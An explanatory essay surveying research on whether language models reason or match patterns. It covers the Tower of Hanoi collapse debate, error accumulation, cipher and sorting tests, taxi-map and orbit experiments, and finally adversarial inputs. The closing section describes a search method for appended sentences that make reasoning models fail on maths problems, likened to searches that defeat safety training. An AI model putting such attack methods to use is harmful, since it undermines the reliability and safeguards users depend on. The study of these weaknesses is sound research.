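Unlike the car wash question, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't depend on an unstated fact. The solver must move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle would fall in area II of Dreyfus's table, among the simple formal problems where he expected programs to do well.

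Conventional programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. To move *n* discs, they move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it, handling each smaller stack in the same way. The number of moves, M(n), satisfies M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. An experimenter can therefore add discs to lengthen the puzzle without changing the method, and test how many discs a language model can handle.

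### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this at Apple with four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a row with one gap, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
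| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The models had to write out every move. A simulator checked that each move was legal and that the last one reached the goal, so a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

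On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. In River Crossing, accuracy collapsed at three pairs for most of them.

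The amount of thinking also grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was close to collapse, and then it shrank, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, models often kept going after finding the answer. Claude solved a two-disc puzzle, which takes three moves, and then repeated the same solution six times.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help, because following a procedure should take less work than devising one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), presenting the results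 as more evidence that even reasoning models cannot reason reliably outside their training distribution.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that a long list of moves may not fit within a model's token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves).

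The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. In a corrected version, Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggested that they choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

A model that only cut its answer short would make no illegal moves before stopping. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports a repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer reached the 30,000-token limit. Abbreviating long answers is not the main reason the models failed, though some may well do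 it.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which no sequence of crossings can solve, so the models scored zero on them whatever they answered. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

That defence holds for the models Apple tested but not for every model of the time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can serve at most three pairs. With a four-person boat it reliably took 100 pairs across. That puzzle has a simple solution, in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the same two steps repeat until everyone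 is over. But the solution takes 197 crossings, so length alone did not make the model fail. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences work.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs is then

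P(n) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | *p* = 99% | *p* = 99.9% | *p* = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one error in 10,000 moves solves the ten-disc puzzle about 90 percent of the time. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which falls to 81, 66, 44, 19 and then 4 percent at 15 discs. On a chart of success against number of discs, this looks like a sudden breakdown, although the model's error rate per move hasn't changed.

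Researchers have sometimes treated a sudden drop in accuracy as evidence of pattern matching. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proposed that as puzzles grow, accuracy should decline gradually under genuine algorithmic reasoning and collapse abruptly under pattern matching. But they also give the formula above and note that it produces a sharp collapse. Their test would therefore misclassify a system that follows the right algorithm but makes rare errors.

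Shojaee and colleagues answered a version of this argument by having DeepSeek R1 always choose its most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and did so at slightly fewer discs than with random sampling, which had let the model solve 18.2 percent of the eight-disc puzzles. This shows that random sampling doesn't cause the collapse. Accumulated error still could, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

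The simple formula doesn't explain all of Apple's results. Claude solved five discs nearly every time and almost never solved eight. If "nearly every time" means 95 percent, a constant error rate would let it solve eight discs 66 percent of the time, so Claude must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. It also got past move 100 with ten discs but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both.

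Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a mechanism that could make the fall steeper. At each step of a repetitive task, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones. If it gives the irrelevant ones slightly too much weight, these small errors add up as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy,

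a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a basic noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are standard gamma functions. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If *c* is the number of moves, a model that solves five discs 95 percent of the time would then solve eight only 4 percent of the time, which is much closer to what Apple saw.

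Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, and better than a constant error rate did, but it failed completely in one case. A version in which the errors partly cancel fitted about as well. The results are therefore good evidence that accumulated error can make a model fail on long tasks, but weaker evidence for this exact account of how the error grows.

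Accumulated error is a poor explanation for failures on very short puzzles. In one River Crossing attempt with only two pairs and five crossings, Claude misapplied a rule it had just restated. It rejected several legal positions as violations, then broke the rule by leaving an actor with the other actor's agent, and declared the solution perfect.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why models think less as they approach collapse. Lawsen mentions that on large puzzles, models tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves. This would reduce the thinking and leave the model without a written record of where the discs are, which might cause some of the errors. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw Gemini's effort fall similarly and interpreted this as implicit recognition that the puzzle was too hard. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

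The drop in effort may not occur in all reasoning models. *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of interactive visual puzzles, compared how much ten models thought about the hardest and easiest quarters of its tasks. Stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hard tasks, while weaker ones thought for almost as long about the easy ones.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had used, to solve a 15-disc puzzle by writing a short program that prints the moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

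Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming courses, since a model could reproduce the program from memory just as it can recite a riddle. But if a model can state a correct general method, even from memory, its failure to list 255 moves shows that it can't reliably carry out the method in one long answer, not that it lacks the method.

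*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated finding a method from carrying it out by giving models a task in which every step was specified. The models received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they were given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without thinking, even Qwen3-32B, the best open-weight model in this test, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

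Under the assumption of constant accuracy, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

This gives an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. When Sinha and colleagues had reasoning models add many numbers in a single answer, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step, the figure in the last column of the table.

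The researchers also found that models became less accurate as a task went on. Both the growing length of the text and the models' own mistakes contributed. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models without thinking made more errors later, including very large ones. Qwen3 models with thinking did not. Errors caused by earlier errors probably contribute little to the accuracy collapse Apple reported, because one illegal move makes an answer wrong and further errors can't lower the score.

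If models fail at carrying out the method, it is less surprising that Apple's researchers didn't help them by supplying the algorithm. A model that has already learned how to solve the Tower of Hanoi gains nothing from being given the algorithm again. Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where supplying an algorithm did not help either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. It doesn't specify which move comes next, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

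Sinha and colleagues argue that Apple's models must have had the right plan because they followed it for many moves, but Apple's simulator checked only whether moves were legal, not whether they brought the puzzle closer to a solution. A player with no plan can make legal moves indefinitely. Something like this happened when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi together, taking turns to propose the next few moves. They struggled with four or more discs. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. This looks more like a failure to plan than a slip in carrying out a plan.

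*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues more generally that models fail at long tasks because they choose whatever looks best at the moment. In its experiments, an early short-sighted choice usually ruined the attempt, and making the system look several steps ahead helped a great deal. This explanation fits River Crossing and Blocks World, where many legal moves lead away from a solution. It explains the running totals less well, since that task involved no choices.

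### A million moves without a mistake

If long answers prevent a model from applying a method it knows, shorter ones should fix the problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed at around eight discs. They took this as evidence that the failure came from a limit in the model itself rather than from the length of its output.

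Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further with the same idea and got the opposite result. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and worked as follows:

1. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.
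2. The model returned one move and the resulting position.
3. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confusion.
4. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then passed the new position to the next request.

If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, the correct one wins the vote with probability

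1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. With one error in 1,000 answers and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Over the whole puzzle, that leaves roughly a 0.1 percent chance of any mistake. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly go wrong within the first 10,000 moves.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. One position took 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the bottom disc of a stack for the top one. The researchers included the rule about long and badly formatted answers partly to prevent such repeated errors.

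In an earlier measurement from the same study, the model made one move at a time, and its error rate hardly changed as the researchers added discs, so individual moves were not much harder in bigger puzzles. This suggests that the error rate rose in Apple's test because the model had to keep track of the position through a long answer.

The experiment comes close to showing that the collapse was a slip of performance. But besides removing the long answer, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a hint by supplying the rule. They defend this by saying that models usually suggest the same rule without being given it. The rule may still explain why they succeeded where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had failed, since in the earlier experiment Gemini had to work out a plan from the middle of the puzzle every time. The rule is also much easier to apply one move at a time than Apple's recursive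 algorithm, which requires the model to keep track of which smaller stack it is moving and why.

The result shows that a small model can apply an explicit rule to a position very reliably. It doesn't show that the model would have organised the work this way on its own, because a conventional program stored the position, counted the votes and decided when to continue. The million correct moves were therefore an achievement of the whole system. Similarly, wrong moves in Apple's test were partly due to a format that allowed no checking.

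### Newer models on long tasks

Later models can handle longer tasks, but they still become less reliable as tasks grow. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles in April 2026. Three of the puzzles were also in Apple's set, and the others included sudoku and Rubik's cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped quickly, often by more than 50 percent, once a puzzle passed a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that improved on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily improve on another. A single error rate per step could explain the collapse more easily than this uneven improvement.

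Outside puzzles, a model can usually correct its mistakes, so the formula for a perfect run is too pessimistic if the model notices them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. Agents seldom caught their first mistake. In 84.1 percent of the failed runs in software engineering and general computer use, the last step looked correct on its own.

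The decline with length also appears in models from autumn 2026, which have since helped to prove major mathematical theorems. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Accumulated error does not explain the whole drop, because a longer chain of events is also harder to design. The model's score fell least when it used Codex CLI, which lets it run and correct its code before finishing.

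## How failures follow what a model was trained on

Most of the studies described so far use a model's mistakes to infer what it probably learned, because the developers of leading models don't publish their training text. Researchers get more direct evidence when they use public collections of web text to estimate how common a task is in training, or train a model on examples they choose. They can then compare tasks that are equally hard but differ in how common they are in the training text. A system with a general method should do about as well on both, while one that matches patterns should do worse on the rarer task. The reversal curse experiments on invented people took this approach.

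### Common ciphers and likely sentences

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding means counting back the same number of places, so someone who can decode one shift can decode them all. But people don't use all 25 shifts equally often. Forum members use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious one for explaining the idea. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that these three shifts were the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text.

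They gave GPT-4 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 ciphers, always stating the shift and including an example. It decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and 50 percent with a shift of 13. For every other shift it scored below 3 percent. The size of the shift can't explain this, since GPT-4 scored only 2 percent on a shift of 2, which lies between the two easiest. Nor can trouble with spelling, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 test words correctly. Its scores don't perfectly match how common each shift is in C4, where 13 is by far the most common, because it did better on 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training text may contain a different mix of documents.

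They found similar gaps on other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculating | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
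| Sorting numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the second has no special use. The last two rows are the most informative. GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions, which suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, but alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse.

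McCoy and colleagues also predicted that GPT-4 would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer, however unusual the sentence is. But if the network estimates that factor imprecisely, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of the messages when the answer was a normal sentence and 13 percent when it was a jumble of words. It decoded one message as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users" when the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users".

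A preference for likely sentences can help when the input is unclear. Someone reading smudged handwriting also relies on what the writer probably meant. But the coded message is perfectly legible, so a reliable decoder would have no uncertainty for the preference to resolve. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that language models do worse on the unlikely cases, not that they cannot do these tasks. They mostly used simple prompts, and noted that asking for step-by-step work can raise accuracy a lot.

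In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones, but many of its scores were too close to 100 percent to show a difference. On harder tests, part of the difference reappeared. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was unlikely. Its accuracy on the cipher test ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

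o1-preview also used more thinking tokens on some unfamiliar tasks. It scored 100 percent on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9 percent on those made from second letters, but the second-letter version took far more thinking tokens. For three of the five kinds of task, the common and rare versions took about the same amount of thinking. A system with a general method might well need more steps on an unfamiliar task and still get it right, so extra thinking is much weaker evidence of pattern matching than GPT-4's score of 2 percent on a shift of 2.

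### Letter strings and sliding tiles

C4 is only a stand-in for OpenAI's training text, and rare tasks may differ from common ones in ways that nobody has measured. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by training small models from scratch on an artificial task. The models received strings of letters and instructions to apply two operations in order. One operation shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models wrote out the intermediate string before the answer, so if they were told to shift APPLE and then move its first letter, they should have written NCCYR and then CCYRN.

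Zhao and colleagues found that models were always right on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. They then trained a model on every combination except moving twice and asked it to move twice. Its intermediate steps were right every time, but its final answer was right only 0.01 percent of the time. Every training example that began with a move had continued with a shift, and the researchers think the model used the most similar combination it had seen instead.

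In another test, the researchers trained a model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the other. The model got every answer right, but all its intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could apply them in the order it was trained on and still reach the right string. Anyone who scored only the answers would have concluded that the model had generalised perfectly.

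Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to reach four. Inserting a stray symbol into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one. Finetuning on a small amount of new data quickly repaired some of these failures. A model could handle a new combination of operations after finetuning on data in which about 1.5 examples in 10,000 used that combination. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It may equally mean that the model had already learned both operations and needed only a few examples showing that they could be combined that way.

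Their paper also offers a theorem. If no error can cost more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here R_test is the expected error on the test problems, R_train is the average error on the n training examples, and Δ measures how different the two kinds of problem are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so it guarantees that a model with a low training error will do well on similar problems but does not predict that it will do badly on different ones. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. So the evidence that unfamiliar combinations cause failure comes entirely from the experiments.

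Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. To make the training data, Bhatia solved a million random boards with a conventional program and wrote each starting board and its moves as a single sequence of symbols. At first the network mostly produced impossible moves. After training, it solved 99.9 percent of new random boards. The puzzle has more than 10 trillion possible boards, so the network could not have memorised the solutions.

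Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. The network was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97 percent.

Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. Bhatia found that accuracy was nearly perfect on boards of ordinary difficulty but fell steeply on easier ones, the opposite of what you would expect from a person learning the game.

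The training data did contain easy positions, since each of the million solutions passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. But no sequence started with an easy board. The network apparently did not treat a position written out at the start as equivalent to the same position reached by a series of moves, although the two are the same for the puzzle. Its method was general enough to cover trillions of scrambled boards, but not every board.

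### Taxi routes and the map behind them

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a network recognises that two sequences lead to the same place. They trained transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections, based on records of New York taxi rides. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks through the streets.

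The models gave good directions. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes used only real streets, and the first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. But choosing a legal next move can be very easy. The researchers give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

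They therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. The same continuations are possible from there whichever way the taxi came, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones for both routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on shortest and altered shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

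They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid when the replacement turns were random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

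The training data for the two models trained on efficient routes contained almost nothing like a wrong turn, and a few wrong turns were enough to ruin their directions. The model trained on random walks, which included many roundabout routes, was much less affected. Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that all three models were very far from recovering the street map.

For the random-walk model, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. At 99.6 percent of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90 percent of the time. To check that the model used this information, they edited the activity to indicate a different intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the model then usually chose the correct turn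 for the new location. They also found what they call a goal compass, activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible turns to the model losing track of the taxi's location. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so the signal for one can drown out a weak signal for another. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of positions in training met these conditions, compared with 5.4 percent in the test behind the strange map. The model then behaves as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection and may choose a street that does not exist at the taxi's actual location. Because the errors depend on these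 conditions, they would not look random even if the model's map were correct.

This explanation also casts doubt on the test that compares pairs of routes. In all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The long continuations then led it into conditions in which it no longer tracks its location correctly.

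When the researchers strengthened the correct location signal after every move, the share of routes with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In their version of the detour test, the share that reached the destination rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The intervention supplies the taxi's location, which is part of the task, so it is not a pure test of competence. But it does not supply the streets that lead away from that location, so the extra legal turns are good evidence that the network had learned the streets correctly. More than a quarter of the detoured routes still failed, so an accurate map is not enough for reliable navigation.

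The original conclusion holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 percent of the intersections from its activity, and its success rate with frequent detours was zero. The same kind of network, also trained to predict the next turn, had learned a map from one set of routes but not from the other.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

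A network might also predict well by learning a different regularity from the one the researchers had in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law,

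F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The method itself was sound, because a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to the correct law in all five samples.

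The researchers compare the model to Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force. But someone who had learned only Kepler's ellipses would predict orbits very well and might still fail to predict forces, so the model's failure does not show that it lacked any general rule.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the model received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The network started with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the earlier positions so that the models would learn to tolerate errors in their own predictions.

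What these models learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. So if the star's mass is fixed, as it was in these simulations, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next. With only two positions available, the network's activity encoded the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 positions, the match for force fell to about 0.9, but the activity now encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly. The models with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

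These results show that a transformer can find either rule, and that training for accurate prediction may favour Kepler's. They don't show that a transformer will find Newton's law by itself, because the researchers chose the limit of two positions knowing what the law requires. The researchers also measured what they could read from the network's activity, which does not establish that the network uses that information. Still, fitting an ellipse is a general method for predicting orbits, though it does not extend to forces. It tracks the structure that makes the prediction correct, so it is not pattern matching as defined here.

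### Whether large models are different

Each of these networks learned from one narrow kind of data. If a model has been trained only on four-letter strings, little in its training data prepares it for five-letter ones, whereas a large language model's training data covers ciphers, maps and orbits in many forms. The small models may therefore fail because their training data was too narrow, not because the method is limited.

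The taxi experiments partly support this objection. The model trained on altered shortest routes had 31 million of them in its training data, over ten times as many routes as the model trained on shortest routes, but it handled detours no better. The random-walk model was trained on 91 million routes and handled detours much better. Extra data apparently helped only when it was more varied. A larger network can also do worse. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models, one with internal representations about a quarter as wide as the other's. With detours, the narrower model reached its destination 77.5 percent of the time and the wider one 63.1 percent.

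Evidence about larger language models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their letter strings and saw much the same failures. This tests how larger models learn a new, narrow task, so it is weak evidence about what they learned from ordinary text. The 2024 taxi study also included a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved it every time when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and scored 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 seems to lack a coherent picture of the seating, but the taxi model also did poorly on a similar measure even though its map was accurate.

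In the study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though such models can state Newton's law. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise which law to use as well as apply it.

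There is also evidence that large models learn general procedures, such as the orderly steps for word problems that Qu and Gomes found inside Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models have helped prove open conjectures, whose proofs did not appear in any training text. Zhao's small models failed when familiar steps came in a new combination, so their failures are a poor guide to models that can combine steps in new ways. This holds even if each step of a new proof resembles something in the training text, as a defender of the pattern-matching account could argue, because the combination is still new.

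Other studies suggest that large models use a mixture of methods. Vafa and colleagues cite research in which a language model did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together cover most sums. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models formed useful representations of new information in a prompt but sometimes failed to use them when a task required it.

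## Inputs designed to make a system fail

A model that relies on a mixture of methods may fail on inputs that none of them can handle. If these inputs are rare, an ordinary test will probably miss them. An adversary, meaning a person or program that tries to make the system fail, can search for them and needs to find only one.

Suppose a fraction *q* of all possible inputs make a system fail. A test on random inputs will show an error rate of about *q*, but an adversary who tries N random inputs will find at least one failure with probability

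1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If a system has a 0.001 probability of failing on each input, it scores about 99.9 percent on the test, yet an adversary who tries 5,000 inputs has about a 99 percent chance of finding one that makes it fail. Real adversaries can do better, because they learn from failed attempts. A successful search therefore proves that a weak point exists, but it is poor evidence of how common weak points are.

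A failure found by deliberate search is weak evidence that a system only matches patterns, because a long enough search would probably also find failures in a system that understood the task. The kind of mistake the system makes is more informative than the fact that someone found one. People use similar searches to find inputs that make language models disregard their safety training.

### A remark about cats

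In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that would make a reasoning model get mathematics problems wrong without changing the problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query thousands of times, so the researchers searched on a cheaper model and then tested the sentences they found on a stronger one.

1. They gave 2,000 problems to DeepSeek V3 and kept the 1,618 it solved.
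2. GPT-4o added some text before or after each problem, V3 answered, and another model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. This produced a wrong answer on 574 problems, or 35 percent.
3. They gave those 574 altered problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which got 114 wrong.
4. People checked the 114. About 60 percent still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80 percent of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.
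5. From these the researchers picked three sentences that could follow any problem.

The 35 percent in step 2 is weaker evidence of the added text's effect than it seems. If V3 made a random error on 2 percent of its attempts, it would fail about a third of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, even if the added text had no effect.

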